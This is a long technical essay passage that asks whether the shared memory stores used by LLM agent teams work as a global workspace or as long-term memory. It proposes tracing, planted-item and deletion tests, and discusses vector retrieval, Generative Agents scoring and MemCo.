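Global workspace theory starts from the observation that people can keep only a handful of unrelated items in mind, which it was meant to explain. If being retrievable were enough to count as available, the theory would contradict that observation. With suitable cues, most adults can recall an old address, the names of several teachers and the meanings of thousands of words. The theory would imply that all of these are being broadcast now, and that the person is conscious of them all at once. The workspace would also no longer differ from long-term memory, because it would already contain any memory that a cue could revive.

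The argument also applies to agents, whether or not they have experiences. If retrievable notes counted as broadcast, every record an agent had ever written would count as broadcast all the time. A developer who learned that the server note was broadcast could not infer from this whether the date-parser agent was likely to act on it.

Someone might accept part of this conclusion, since philosophers have argued that people's minds include things they have to look up. In Andy Clark and David Chalmers's best-known example, Otto relies on a notebook for facts that other people would remember. Clark and Chalmers hold that the notebook's contents can be among his beliefs. Critics reply that people would then believe everything on Google. In *Extended Cognition and Extended Consciousness*, Chalmers answers that we can count as beliefs only what a person endorses on retrieving it, and perhaps only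 if they also endorsed it before. He says we can then accept any surprising beliefs that remain.

On this view the repair team might well know that the server is down. But people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them, so counting a notebook's contents as beliefs doesn't make them conscious. In the organism.earth interview *What is Extended Mind?*, Chalmers compares looking up a phone number to recalling a memory from outside consciousness, and says that the phone or the internet can in principle be "part of the mind—if not part of consciousness". Clark's *Spreading the Joy?* also concludes that the arguments for extended cognition do not generalise to consciousness. So even the philosophers most willing to count a notebook as part of the mind treat it as a form of memory.

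Developers can easily overlook the difference when they test a store. Block uses the term "refrigerator light illusion" for the mistake that his opponents attribute to Sperling's participants. Someone who sees the light on whenever they open the fridge may conclude that it is always on. Block denies that the participants make this mistake, but developers could. A developer who wants to know whether the agents have the server note might ask each of them whether the test server is up. All five search the store, find the note and answer correctly. But the developer's question prompted them to search, and their own work had not. It would be better to leave the agents alone and check whether the note is in their contexts when their tests fail.

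### When retrieval is fast and automatic

The best reply is that retrieval need not take effort. If software searches the store before every step, without the agent having to ask or wait, there seems to be no practical difference between information the agent can retrieve and information delivered to it.

One of Block's own thought experiments supports this reply. He imagines a "superblindsighter", a patient who has learned to prompt himself at will. Nobody has to ask him whether a line is vertical or horizontal, because the information pops into his thoughts. Block counts this content as access-conscious, even though the patient has no visual experience of the line. The information is still in the same part of the brain as before, but the patient no longer depends on someone else to ask for it.

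The reply is right that speed does not distinguish a broadcast from a lookup. The brain's broadcasts take a fraction of a second to begin, and a database search can be faster. So "direct" has to mean something other than fast, and there are three plausible meanings.

Counting steps is not much use, because every broadcast involves several, in a brain as well as in a computer. Chalmers (1998) suggests a better test in *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*. If stimulating a later mechanism would have the same effect without an earlier one, the later mechanism "screens off" the earlier one, as the visual cortex screens off the retina. To apply this test to the team, someone could disconnect the database and paste the server note into the date-parser agent's context by hand. If the agent behaves exactly as it would have after a search, the database was only a route to the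 context. The same would be true of a database in a push system, so if such a system has a workspace, it lies in the arrangement that selects notes and inserts them into contexts.

Otto has to decide to open his notebook and then read it. Chalmers contrasts him with Clark's example of Diva, who loses the ability to do division through brain damage and regains it when a silicon circuit outside her head is wired into her brain. She doesn't have to look anything up. An agent that calls a search tool is like Otto, because it has to act and then read the results. Automatic search removes the decision, so retrieval is more direct in that respect.

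Most automatic search still needs a correct query, because its results depend on the agent's current task, however often it runs. The superblindsighter, by contrast, can ask himself what is in his blind field without already suspecting that it is a line. A search tied to the current task is least reliable for news like the server note, because nobody can predict who will need to read it.

A workspace can still make heavy use of queries. For example, He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, built a small language model called AFGW whose four modules can communicate only through a workspace. One module can read who holds each object and another can read where each person is, so answering "Where is the football?" requires both. Every module receives each broadcast without asking for it, and the broadcast then helps shape the queries the modules send to their own memories.

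He and Wu tested how the message worked by swapping it for one from a different scenario. In the original scenario, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. After the swap, a receiver that ignored the message would answer "room", and one that passed on the other scenario's answer would say "kitchen". Only a receiver that took Bill's name from the message and looked him up in its own memory would say "hospital". In 2,048 such cases, the models gave the answer that required combining the two sources 97% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the swap. When the researchers kept the swapped message but restored the receiver's original memory queries, the swap lost its effect in all but one case.

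In AFGW, the message arrives first and changes what the receiver looks up. The server note could work the same way. Once it was in the date-parser agent's context, the agent would have a reason to check which of its tests use the server, which its work on dates would never have suggested. The evidence comes from a very small model in a toy world, and its designers deliberately closed off every other route between the modules. He and Wu also found that a different workspace model made almost no use of its broadcast, so even direct availability does not guarantee that information gets used.

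For a team of agents, the most useful meaning of "direct" is that delivery does not depend on what the receiver happens to be doing. If $O_t^i$ is the set of situations that agent $i$ might be in at step $t$, and $C_t^i(o)$ is what its context would contain in situation $o$, then a note $x$ is directly available to that agent when

$$x \in C_t^i(o) \quad \text{for every } o \in O_t^i$$

A search by topic meets this condition only for notes that match everything the agent might be working on. But the software could instead query the store before every step for all notes written since the agent's last step, whatever their topic. This is still a query, but it delivers every new note to every agent, including the one working on dates. The reply succeeds in this case because retrieval delivers the same notes a push would have.

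In many real systems, a note will arrive in most situations but not all. Block expects that someone could define a notion between narrow and broad accessibility, but warns that it would be hard to do so without being ad hoc. The same warning applies to any fixed percentage of situations a developer might choose as the cut-off for direct availability. Reporting which situations the note fails to reach is more informative, since a store that misses only the agents writing documentation is much less of a problem than one that misses the agents about to run tests.

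## A procedure for classifying a store

A developer who wants to report which agents a store fails to reach must decide before any test which processes it should reach. Otherwise, the same store can look like a workspace or a long-term memory, depending on which receivers one counts.

### Fix the boundary

The receivers can be the agents in a team or the parts of a single agent. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw the boundary around one agent, so their receivers are that agent's modules for perception, belief and planning. In *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026) rate commercial products at two boundaries and fix the boundary before giving any rating. For a bare language model, their candidate workspace is the running set of numbers that each layer reads and updates. For a product with tools and memory, it is the conversation history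 plus the results the tools return.

For the repair team, the question is whether the login agent's news reaches the date-parser agent. The receivers are therefore the five agents, and the candidate workspace is the store plus the software that moves notes between it and the agents' contexts.

A process should count as a receiver only if what it receives can change what it does for the team. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes groups of four agents with a common store. In one of the two implementations, a small monitoring model also read and rated every step, but its ratings went into a log that no agent saw. Counting the monitor as a receiver would exaggerate how widely the agents shared information.

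Agents that run on the same language model can be separate receivers if each has its own context and task. But Tait and colleagues don't count repeated calls to one model as separate receivers if only the prompts differ. A program that uses one model to generate five characters' lines from a single transcript probably has only one receiver.

### Follow one item from writing to use

The next step is to pick one record and follow it through the logs, asking five questions:

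1. Who starts the transfer: the receiver (pull), or the sender or the system (push)?
2. Must the receiver already know what to ask for, as it does when it searches by topic?
3. How many receivers get it in the same cycle, meaning one round in which every agent takes a step? A broadcast reaches most of them, while a search reaches only the agent that ran it.
4. Does it act on anything between uses, or does it lie idle like any stored record?
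5. What removes it? In a workspace, new content soon displaces old content. A stored record stays until it expires or someone deletes or overwrites it.

Abrahamsson and colleagues print a log detailed enough to answer all five questions. Two of the four agents each had half of an arithmetic problem and needed the other's result to finish it. Their prompts described the store as scratch space and never mentioned other agents. At 21:24:17, one agent saved the number 39 under the name C_A. The agent that needed it listed the names in the store 33 seconds later, read the number at 21:25:28 and then submitted the right answer.

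The reader started this transfer, and it knew to ask for C_A because its own task used that name. No other agent read the number, and it affected no agent's calculation in the 71 seconds before the transfer. It would have stayed in the store until an agent overwrote it, as happened to another entry in the same run when two agents chose the same name for different results. All five answers fit a long-term memory.

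The transfer also depended on whether agents checked the store again. The prompts told them to "check your workspace again before submitting". With that clause, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read one another's entries in 50 of 50 runs, and without it in 1 of 50. Another researcher built a second implementation from a written protocol and got the same figures. Every agent had looked at the store once at the start, when it was empty. Removing the clause also made agents less likely to save their results, but none of them listed the contents again even when a partner's result was there. A system that pushed new entries to agents would not have needed the reminder.

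For some stores, the procedure can give different answers for different parts of the same record. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes a system in which agents automatically receive summaries of their teammates' pages and can request the full text, so the summary and the page need separate traces. If the summary of the server note includes the fact that the test server is down, the push has delivered everything the date-parser agent needs, but if the summary is just "notes on infrastructure", the agent still has to request the page.

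Receivers per cycle are hard to count when agents can read new entries before the cycle ends. In a later experiment, Abrahamsson and colleagues ran their agents in rounds, so that no agent began a new step until all of them had finished the last one. But each new entry became visible immediately, so a slow agent could read what a fast one had written earlier in the same round. To count accurately, the tester has to freeze the store at the start of each round or hold back new entries until the round ends.

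### Plant an item that nobody would look for

A log can show that a message was delivered to an agent, but not whether the agent used it. Researchers who train agents to communicate had this problem before language-model teams existed. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does. They trained pairs of agents on simple games and found that some agents sent messages that predicted their own next move but had no effect on the other agent. To measure listening, they changed the message and checked whether the receiver's next action changed.

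The same method works for a shared store. The tester plants a record $x$ that no agent has any reason to search for, and decides in advance what each agent $i$ should do differently if it has the record. The effect on that agent is

$$\Delta_i(x) = P_i(\text{expected action} \mid x \text{ in the store}) - P_i(\text{expected action} \mid x \text{ absent})$$

Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the tester estimates both probabilities by running the agent several times from the same saved state. An agent counts as showing uptake if the two probabilities differ by clearly more than chance would produce.

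This test needs a positive control. The tester should put the record directly into each agent's context and exclude from the count any agent whose behaviour doesn't change.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, used a similar control to build group decision tasks. From 200 model-generated candidates, they kept the 57 that agents solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time with only their own share. On the full set of 65 tasks, 15 models averaged 80.7% when one agent had all the facts. When the facts were spread across a group, accuracy was 30.1% even after discussion. Because of the control, task difficulty can't explain that gap.

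A good planted record affects every agent's work but doesn't match any agent's queries. The server note is close to ideal for the repair team. A note about leap years would be a poor choice, because the date-parser agent might well search for it and the other agents could ignore it.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Five agents share a store of 200 records, including one the tester planted. Before each step, every agent retrieves the five records closest to its current task. In the positive control, all five agents changed their next action when they had the planted record.

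Together, the agents retrieve at most 25 different records in one step, so at least 175 of the 200 reach no agent. If the planted record matches only one agent's query, it reaches one of the five agents, or 20%. If the system posts it into every agent's context, it reaches all five.

It helps to compare this with a store that returns records at random. Each agent would then have a 5 in 200 chance of getting the planted record, or 2.5%, and the chance that at least one of the five got it would be

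$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^5 \approx 0.12$$

The chance that all five got it in the same step would be about one in 100 million. If all five agents using a real store get the same item in the same step, luck is not a plausible explanation, but they may all have been looking for the same thing.

Waiting longer raises an agent's chance of seeing the record more in a random store than in a real one. After 20 random draws, each agent would have about a 40% chance of having seen it. In a real store, an agent that spends 20 steps on date formats sends much the same query each time, so it is likely to miss the server note each time.

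| What happens in one step | Receivers the tester counts | Share reached | What the result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record matches one agent's query | Five agents | 1 of 5 (20%) | The store works by retrieval |
| The system posts the record to everyone | Five agents | 5 of 5 (100%) | The store works by push |
| All five agents happen to query for the record | Five agents | 5 of 5 (100%) | A false positive: retrieval looks like push |
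| The record matches one agent's query | Three modules inside that agent | 3 of 3 (100%) | A possible broadcast inside one agent, but not to the team |
| The system posts the record to everyone | Five agents and ten background programs | 5 of 15 (33%) | A false negative: push looks like patchy delivery |

The false positive in the third row can easily happen. In another of their experiments, Abrahamsson and colleagues put each agent's missing number in the store before the run began, to test whether models that rarely saved anything could still retrieve it. The models could, and in the main implementation both agents got the right answer in at least 48 of 50 runs with each of the four models tested. Each agent's task named the missing number, so every agent had a reason to look for it. Someone who treated this as a planted-item test would see almost perfect uptake and might wrongly conclude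 that the store was broadcasting.

The tester can detect this error by keeping the record the same and giving the agents different tasks. A pushed record will still reach all five, while a retrieved one will reach only those whose new tasks lead them to it. Planting several records on unrelated topics also helps, since the agents are unlikely to search for all of them.

The fourth and fifth rows both come from drawing the boundary in the wrong place. In the fourth, the record has reached every module that reads the agent's context, which is relevant to whether that agent has a workspace, but is no evidence that the other four agents have any information about the server.

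Counting reads instead of changed actions can also produce a false positive. With one small model, Abrahamsson and colleagues recorded agents reading other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs, although no agent had listed the store's contents. In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent looked up a name under which it had saved its own result, but another agent had since overwritten it. No run in that set ended with both agents giving the right answer.

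### Alter or delete an item

Besides planting an item to see how many agents a record reaches, an investigator can alter a record that agents already use to see how many of their functions depend on it. If the server note is changed to say that the server is back, an agent that uses the note should start running tests again, report a different status to the user and treat a failed test as a possible bug. If only the status report changes, the note probably affects only that function. Tait and colleagues count an intervention as strong evidence of a workspace only if it changes several functions in predictable ways while leaving the production of candidate contents largely unchanged.

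*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a test of this kind inside a language model. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of France with that of China, the model answered questions about France with China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 functions, such as naming a country's capital, swaps like this produced the answer matching the new representation in 76 of 192 trials. Some tasks were unaffected. After a swap from Spanish to French, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued it in Spanish. Altering a note in a shared store may likewise change only some of an agent's functions, so the tester should report which ones changed.

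These tests need a control for ordinary variation. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang et al., 2026) describes U-Fuzz, a program that looks for failures in how agents use their memories. It copies the memory, makes one change to the copy, and runs the same query on both versions. The change can update a fact, delete one, or alter something unrelated to the query. An unrelated change should not affect the agent's behaviour, so any difference between those two runs measures ordinary variation. Using separate copies also prevents anything an agent writes during one run from affecting the other.

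Deletion can reveal copies that the tester did not know about. If the date-parser agent still waits for the server after someone deletes the note, the information may remain in its context or in a summary that another agent wrote. The tester then has to add that copy to the trace and repeat the test.

Removing the whole store shows whether the agents depend on it only if they have no other way of getting the information. Otherwise, good performance without the store is hard to interpret. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built small agents that could use certain cues in their decisions only through a four-slot workspace. Measures of the agents' access to the cues stayed similar when some of the slots were removed and collapsed when all four were.

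Abrahamsson and colleagues ran a comparable test on a team by giving each agent a private store with the same interface. The number of runs in which both GPT-6 Astra agents got the right answer fell from 49 of 50 to none, and from 47 to none in the second implementation. The agents saved their results just as often in the private stores, so frequent writing is not evidence of broadcast. The test shows that the shared store carried the information, but a team that depends on a searchable memory would also fail without it, so the test does not show that the store is a workspace.

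### Rate the store on six markers

The tests so far mostly concern delivery, but a workspace must also select what it delivers. Tait and colleagues cover both with six markers, which they consider jointly necessary and plausibly sufficient for a workspace-like architecture. The table lists each marker, the main things it excludes, and Tait and colleagues' ratings of four product families (GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek), each rated with the tools and memory its maker documents.

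| Marker | What it requires | What does not count | Rating of the products |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: global availability | Several processes write to a shared state, several read it, and it affects at least two functions | A variable that feeds one function; a "workspace" that only produces explanations | Partial; Weak for DeepSeek |
| M2: concurrency | Several producers and consumers can work without waiting for one another's results | Repeated calls to one model without separate roles | Partial for GPT; Weak for the others |
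| M3: selection | A mechanism chooses among candidates and holds the rest back for that cycle | The last write wins; a fixed rule that ignores evidence | Partial; Weak for DeepSeek |
| M4: limited capacity | Only a set number of items can enter, and a priority rule decides which | Timeouts, truncated text or queue limits | Weak for all |
| M5: persistence with controlled update | Contents survive distractions and change in response to evidence | Rereading a long history; reminders from the evaluator | Partial for GPT and Claude; Weak for the others |
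| M6: goal-directed selection | The current goal affects what enters, where it goes and which action follows | Talk about goals that has no effect on control; a fixed policy in the system prompt | Partial for GPT and Gemini; Weak for the others |

The scale has five ratings. Absent means there is no credible sign of the marker, or one of the exclusions explains the apparent signs. Weak means the signs are inconsistent or may well have another explanation. Partial means the signs are reliable across a defined family of tasks, and the tests control for at least one major alternative explanation. Strong means the reliable signs hold up across several kinds of test and disruption. Indeterminate means evaluators lack the access to reach a stable judgement. Evaluators also record their confidence as low, medium or high, along with the best positive test and an important negative control. If an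 exclusion could plausibly explain a result and no control rules it out, they lower the rating by at least one level.

Abrahamsson and colleagues used a store in which the last write wins, so the exclusion for such stores applies to it. When two agents saved results under the same name, the later result survived because of its timing, without being compared to the earlier one. A store that always shows agents the newest note would fall under the same exclusion, even if it showed the note to every agent.

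Tools and memory improve the ratings mainly on the last two markers, M5 and M6. Tait and colleagues rate bare language models Absent on both, Weak on M4 and Partial on the first three. ChatGPT's memory feature and Claude's file-based memory tool raise M5 to Partial because both keep information between sessions. None of the products rates above Weak on M4, because none has a documented limit on how many items can enter a workspace. These ratings rely mostly on what vendors had published by the end of 2025. Claude's M2 rating is unclear because the paper's text treats it as Partial, while its summary table lists it as Weak.

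Tait and colleagues also rate five designs modeled on global workspace theory, and 23 of the 30 ratings are Strong. They warn that these ratings reflect deliberate engineering to fit the theory. The ratings also seem generous by the researchers' own scale. The architecture that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose gets Strong on all six markers, although it exists only on paper and so has not been through the tests that a Strong rating requires. A developer rating a real store should treat a diagram as evidence of the intended design, and use the planted-item and deletion tests to find out how the software behaves.

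M1 has a more serious gap for anyone classifying a shared store. It requires that processes can read the shared state and that its contents affect them, but not that the contents arrive without being requested. A store that agents only search could therefore meet M1 if at least two functions used the results. The tracing questions and the planted-item test should decide whether a store broadcasts, and M3 and M4 should decide whether it selects what to broadcast. If the repair team's software copied every new note into all five contexts, it would pass the planted-item test but fail M3 and M4.

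## Judging a vector store that agents search

Most agent memory systems search by similarity of meaning by default, according to Hu and colleagues, so a shared store is likely to be a vector store. In such a store, several operations take place between the login agent writing the server note and another agent reading it, and whether the other agent receives the note depends mostly on the query.

### From a note to a prompt

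1. When the login agent saves the note, a neural network called an embedding model turns it into a vector, the list of perhaps several hundred numbers that searches will compare. The store keeps the vector with the text and details such as the author and time.
2. The store adds the vector to an index, which lets later searches find nearby vectors without checking every record.
3. An agent, or the software that runs it, submits a query. The same embedding model turns the query into a vector.
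4. The store returns the $k$ records whose vectors are closest to the query's, where $k$ is a number the developer has set.
5. The software may reorder or trim these records before pasting their text into the agent's context.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half*, which a team of researchers published in 2026, describes much the same sequence, with a filter before the search that narrows the records by age, task or type. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the query vector $q$ and a record vector $d$:

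$$\cos(q, d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert d \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common.

The first two operations happen as soon as the login agent writes the note, and they change nothing for the other four agents. The query comes from the receiver's side. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the system usually infers queries to an agent's memory from the state of the task, rather than taking them from a user's questions. The state of the date-parser agent's task is mostly about dates.

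Similarity search relies on the assumption that a memory is relevant if its meaning is similar to the query's, as *AI Meets Brain* (2025) observes. The server note is an exception because it is relevant to the date-parser agent's tests but isn't about dates. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that retrieval should supply what the agent needs for its next decision, which may not resemble its query.

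The store also returns $k$ records, however poorly they match the query, so an agent may receive several useless notes and still miss the one about the server.

### How a vital note loses

Some systems rank records by more than similarity. The best-known method comes from *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien et al., 2023). *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memories still use this method.

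Each Smallville agent has its own memory stream, a list of observations, plans and conclusions written in ordinary sentences. The agents do not share these streams, so news has to travel by conversation. Sam tells Tom in the grocery store that he is running for mayor, and his candidacy gradually becomes the talk of the town. The scoring method would work equally well on a shared store, though. It takes a description of the agent's current situation as the query and gives every record a score:

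$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the agent last retrieved the record, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a rating from 1 (such as brushing teeth) to 10 (such as a break-up) that the language model assigns when it creates the record. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the query. The software rescales each score so that the lowest in the stream is 0 and the highest is 1, and Park and colleagues set all three weights to 1. The top-scoring records that fit go into the prompt.

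Suppose the repair team's shared store works this way, but with a different rating prompt, because a server failure can be important without being poignant. At 2:20, just after the date-parser agent's tests fail, the software queries the store with the agent's task, to correct the handling of leap years. The agent's prompt has room for two records. Across the store, the time since last retrieval ranges from 0 to 100 hours, importance from 1 to 10, and cosine similarity from 0.10 to 0.90. The numbers are illustrative.

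| Record | Hours since retrieval | Importance rating | Cosine similarity | Scaled recency | Scaled importance | Scaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for leap years at the turn of a century | 0 | 5 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| Date formats in customers' files | 1 | 4 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.90 | 2.22 |
| Test server is down | 0.17 | 9 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 1.94 |

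For the server note, which the login agent wrote ten minutes earlier and nobody has retrieved, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.995^{0.17} - 0.606}{1 - 0.606} + \frac{9 - 1}{9} + \frac{0.14 - 0.10}{0.80} \approx 1.00 + 0.89 + 0.05 = 1.94$$

The note comes third and stays out of the prompt. Without the relevance term it would have come first, with 1.89 against 1.44 and 1.32. Raising its importance to the maximum of 10 would lift its score only to 2.05. Recency can't make up the difference either, because it decays slowly and nearly everything from the past day scores almost as well. Each retrieval also resets a note's recency, so the notes about dates that the agent keeps using continue to score high on it.

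The note would have ranked second if its cosine similarity to the query had been above about 0.37. The similarity might have been that high if the query had described the failed tests as well as the task, since the note mentions failed tests. Whether the agent rewrites good code could therefore depend on the wording of a query template.

### A bottleneck on the way out

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini assess the Smallville agents against four conditions. An agent must have a set of modules working in parallel, contents must compete to enter a workspace, the workspace must maintain and manipulate the contents that get in, and it must broadcast them to enough modules. Both the modules and the workspace's current state must influence which contents get in.

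Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find several workspace-like features in the memory stream. It maintains representations and connects to both perception and action. The agents also manipulate those representations by making and revising plans and by reflecting on recent events. Reflection starts when the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happens two or three times a day. The language model reads the 100 latest records, generates three questions about them, searches the stream for material on each, and writes its conclusions to the stream as new records. They also see "an information bottleneck of sorts" in the retrieval function, because it limits how much of the stream reaches the language model.

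They find two conditions harder to satisfy. They doubt that the agent has separate parallel modules, because the stream handles perceptions, beliefs, desires and plans alike. Nothing competes to enter the stream either, because everything the agent processes enters it. They conclude that, if the theory is right, these agents are not plausibly conscious, and they propose a redesigned agent in which contents compete to enter a central workspace.

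The stream stores everything and limits only what is retrieved, which supports calling it a long-term memory. It has the capacity and the idle contents that psychologists attribute to long-term memory. In the Smallville agent, records compete for a place in the prompt. If the agent has a workspace, the prompt is a better candidate than the stream, which would be one of the workspace's sources.

The manipulation is weaker evidence for a workspace than it first appears, because during reflection the language model works on copies in its prompt, and the stream only supplies the material and stores the conclusions. People do something similar when they think over memories of their week, and they may remember what they concluded. The stream's central position is stronger evidence. Every plan and reaction in a Smallville agent draws on the stream, so what one function writes can affect all the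 others, as it could in a workspace.

Sharing the stream among several agents would also answer the objection that one agent's beliefs and plans may not be parallel processors, since five agents with their own contexts and tasks are. If each of them reflected as the Smallville agents do, it would read the 100 latest records whatever it was working on. The server note could then reach the date-parser agent without a matching query, but it might arrive hours after that agent had rewritten its code.

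### One vector store, many modules

In *A Concurrent Modular Agent*, Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) describe robots they built with modules that run in parallel. These modules handle functions such as vision, planning and conversation, and many use a language model. Each module can write to and query one shared vector store, and can also send text messages directly to other modules. Maruyama and colleagues call the store the "global state" but also describe its purpose as long-term memory.

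One of the robots, Plantbot, is a living plant on a wheeled base. In an early version, a central chat module collected the other modules' outputs and combined them into responses that drove the robot. The later version replaced the chat module with the vector store. One module turns soil readings into sentences such as "The soil is dry" and saves them to the store. An action module retrieves records from the store and decides whether the robot should act, so a soil reading affects the robot's movements only if that module's query returns it. The store is a memory by the tracing questions set out earlier, and the redesign removed the part that most resembled a workspace.

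The direct messages are pushed rather than retrieved, but each goes to a single module. MQTT, the protocol that carries them, normally lets any number of receivers subscribe to a topic, so it could have supported broadcasting. Maruyama and colleagues used it only for one-to-one messages, which resemble the links in the Conscious Turing Machine.

The humanoid robot ALTER3 has 20 modules, some of which read the store by date. A summariser reads the 10 latest memories and saves a summary, and another module updates the robot's autobiography from the latest 20. Neither needs a query that resembles the new record. But if 15 records arrive between two of the summariser's reads, it misses the first five. The other modules also still have to retrieve its summary. A prompt modifier is the closest component to a broadcaster. It changes the instructions of several key modules in response to reports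 on the whole system. It can influence those modules without a query from them, although the changed instructions need not include the original information.

The robot ALTER3 ran for 14 hours at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Maruyama and colleagues credit the shared memory and the system reports with keeping the robot's modules coherent. ALTER3 had both throughout, so the run can't show how much the searchable store contributed.

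### Promoting private records to a common memory

A plain vector store keeps whatever an agent writes. Some newer systems have entry rules, which resemble the competition that the Smallville stream lacked. *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent a local memory and promotes some of its records to a global memory that all the agents can use.

Before promotion, the system removes details that apply only to one place. The current location of a kettle stays local, while the procedure of filling a vessel and then heating it can become a general record. The system then counts the past episodes that support the general record, $n^+$, and those that contradict it, $n^-$. It promotes the record if a cautious estimate of its success rate is at least 0.35. With $s = n^+ + n^-$ and $z \approx 1.645$, the estimate is

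$$W = \frac{n^+ + \frac{z^2}{2} - z\sqrt{\frac{n^+ n^-}{s} + \frac{z^2}{4}}}{s + z^2}$$

A record with one supporting episode scores 0.27, which is too low to get in. A record with two supporting episodes and none against scores 0.43, and one with three supporting and one against scores 0.36, so both would get in.

MemCo's promotion of records to the global memory is selective, but it differs from a workspace's selection. Each record has to pass a threshold but doesn't have to beat any other record. The global memory has no fixed size, and in one experiment it held 426 records. Promotion also favours lessons that have held up repeatedly, whereas a workspace has to admit urgent news the first time it appears. MemCo would probably never promote the server note, because the note describes a temporary condition in one place. The process looks more like how people form general knowledge from repeated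 experiences.

A promoted record reaches an agent only when the system retrieves it. At every step, MemCo builds a query from the agent's goal, observations, available actions and progress, and retrieves at most five local and five global records. Liao and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. In unfamiliar rooms, agents succeeded on 89.64% of tasks with local memory alone, 97.14% with global memory alone and 97.86% with both. Accuracy fell when they replaced MemCo's matching on state, phase and goal with cosine similarity, and also when they pasted in five records from each store without adapting them to the decision.

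These results are good evidence that agents benefit from one another's past experience and that similarity of meaning is a poor guide to what they need. They don't show whether agents can pass new information to one another while they work, because Liao and colleagues built the memories before the test and froze the local ones, and each agent did its tasks alone.

### When the software runs the query

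MemCo retrieves memories without its agents deciding to search, which makes it an example of the hardest case to classify. Automatic retrieval is common. *SemaClaw* reports that most production systems retrieve once at the start of a task and then let the agent search as it goes. MIRIX, a system that Hu and colleagues describe, searches all six of its memory stores for every query. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) instead uses a small classifier to decide at each turn whether the agent needs its memory.

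Developers have good reason to automate retrieval, because an agent that wrongly believes it already has the facts won't search, and nothing will reveal the omission. Hu and colleagues call this a silent failure. Automatic search prevents it but can still return the wrong records.

Automatic retrieval resembles push in that the system controls when notes arrive, but each agent's current task still determines which notes it gets. If the software searched the store for all five agents at 2:11, each would get notes about its own work, and perhaps none would get the server note.

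Automatic retrieval has a close equivalent in human memory, which *Recovered memories of trauma as a special (or not so special) form* describes as direct retrieval. A cue brings back a memory quickly, without a deliberate search and often without the person wanting it. An agent calling a search tool corresponds to generative retrieval, a slower, controlled search for a particular memory. Psychologists also distinguish free recall, which happens without external help, from cued recall, which is prompted by something outside, such as the first letter of a name. Cued recall is less like automatic retrieval than direct retrieval is, because people in cued-recall tests are usually trying to remember.

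A memory that comes to mind unbidden was already in long-term memory. *Involuntary and voluntary recall of musical memories* quotes the psychologist Dorthe Berntsen, who holds that involuntary remembering uses the same episodic memory system as deliberate remembering. *Pattern reinstatement and attentional control overlap during episodic long-term memory retrieval* summarises Endel Tulving's account, in which recall needs a compatible cue as well as a stored trace. So recall still needs a cue even when nobody decides to search.

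*Involuntary and voluntary memory retrieval relies on distinct neural representations* reports, from recent brain recordings, that involuntary retrieval quickly brought back sensory details, whereas voluntary retrieval brought back more compressed representations after a delay. This complicates the idea that a single system handles both kinds of recall. But the differences arise after retrieval begins, so they give no reason to think that the memory was being broadcast before the cue.

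Vector search is fairly similar to some accounts of human recall. *An embedded computational framework of memory* models how people recall lists of words by letting a cue activate all stored traces at once, each in proportion to its similarity to the cue. The model then uses cosine similarity to identify the word and reports it only if the match exceeds a threshold. Many vector stores have no such threshold. People also seem to filter more after retrieval, since most memories that everyday cues activate never reach consciousness. In IDA, too, automatically recalled material had to win the competition for the workspace, whereas agent software often pastes search results straight into the context.

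Automatic retrieval by similarity is therefore best described as cued recall that the system triggers. The cue is the text the software puts in the query, so a developer can broaden it. Adding "reasons why these tests might fail" to the date-parser agent's query would make the server note more likely to be retrieved, but someone has to anticipate that kind of news. Automatic retrieval works as a push only if the query ignores the agent's task, as a request for all new notes does.

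### Stores fast enough to use at every step

Khan and Lipizzi (2026), in *Memory in the Loop*, make the best case for promoting a searchable store to something more than long-term memory. They argue that a store can serve as extended working memory if a lookup costs almost nothing compared with a step of reasoning, and if the agent's loop actually consults it. If memory may take up a share $\beta$ of the total time, a step of reasoning takes $r$ seconds and a lookup takes $c$ seconds, the number of lookups an agent can afford per step is

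$$f_{\max} = \frac{\beta}{1 - \beta} \cdot \frac{r}{c}$$

If an agent takes one-second steps and spends a tenth of each step on memory, it can do about 953 lookups per step in a store inside its own process. With a cloud store and a remote embedding model, it can do 0.36 lookups per step, so it has to ration its searches.

In one experiment, the speed of the store changed what agents did. Two language models sorted 24 security alerts, half of them reworded duplicates, while seeing only the last few exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for a similar earlier one, with a limit of 100 milliseconds per turn for memory. With the fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. With an extra delay of 110 milliseconds per lookup, no check fit within the limit, and the agents repeated 7.2 on average.

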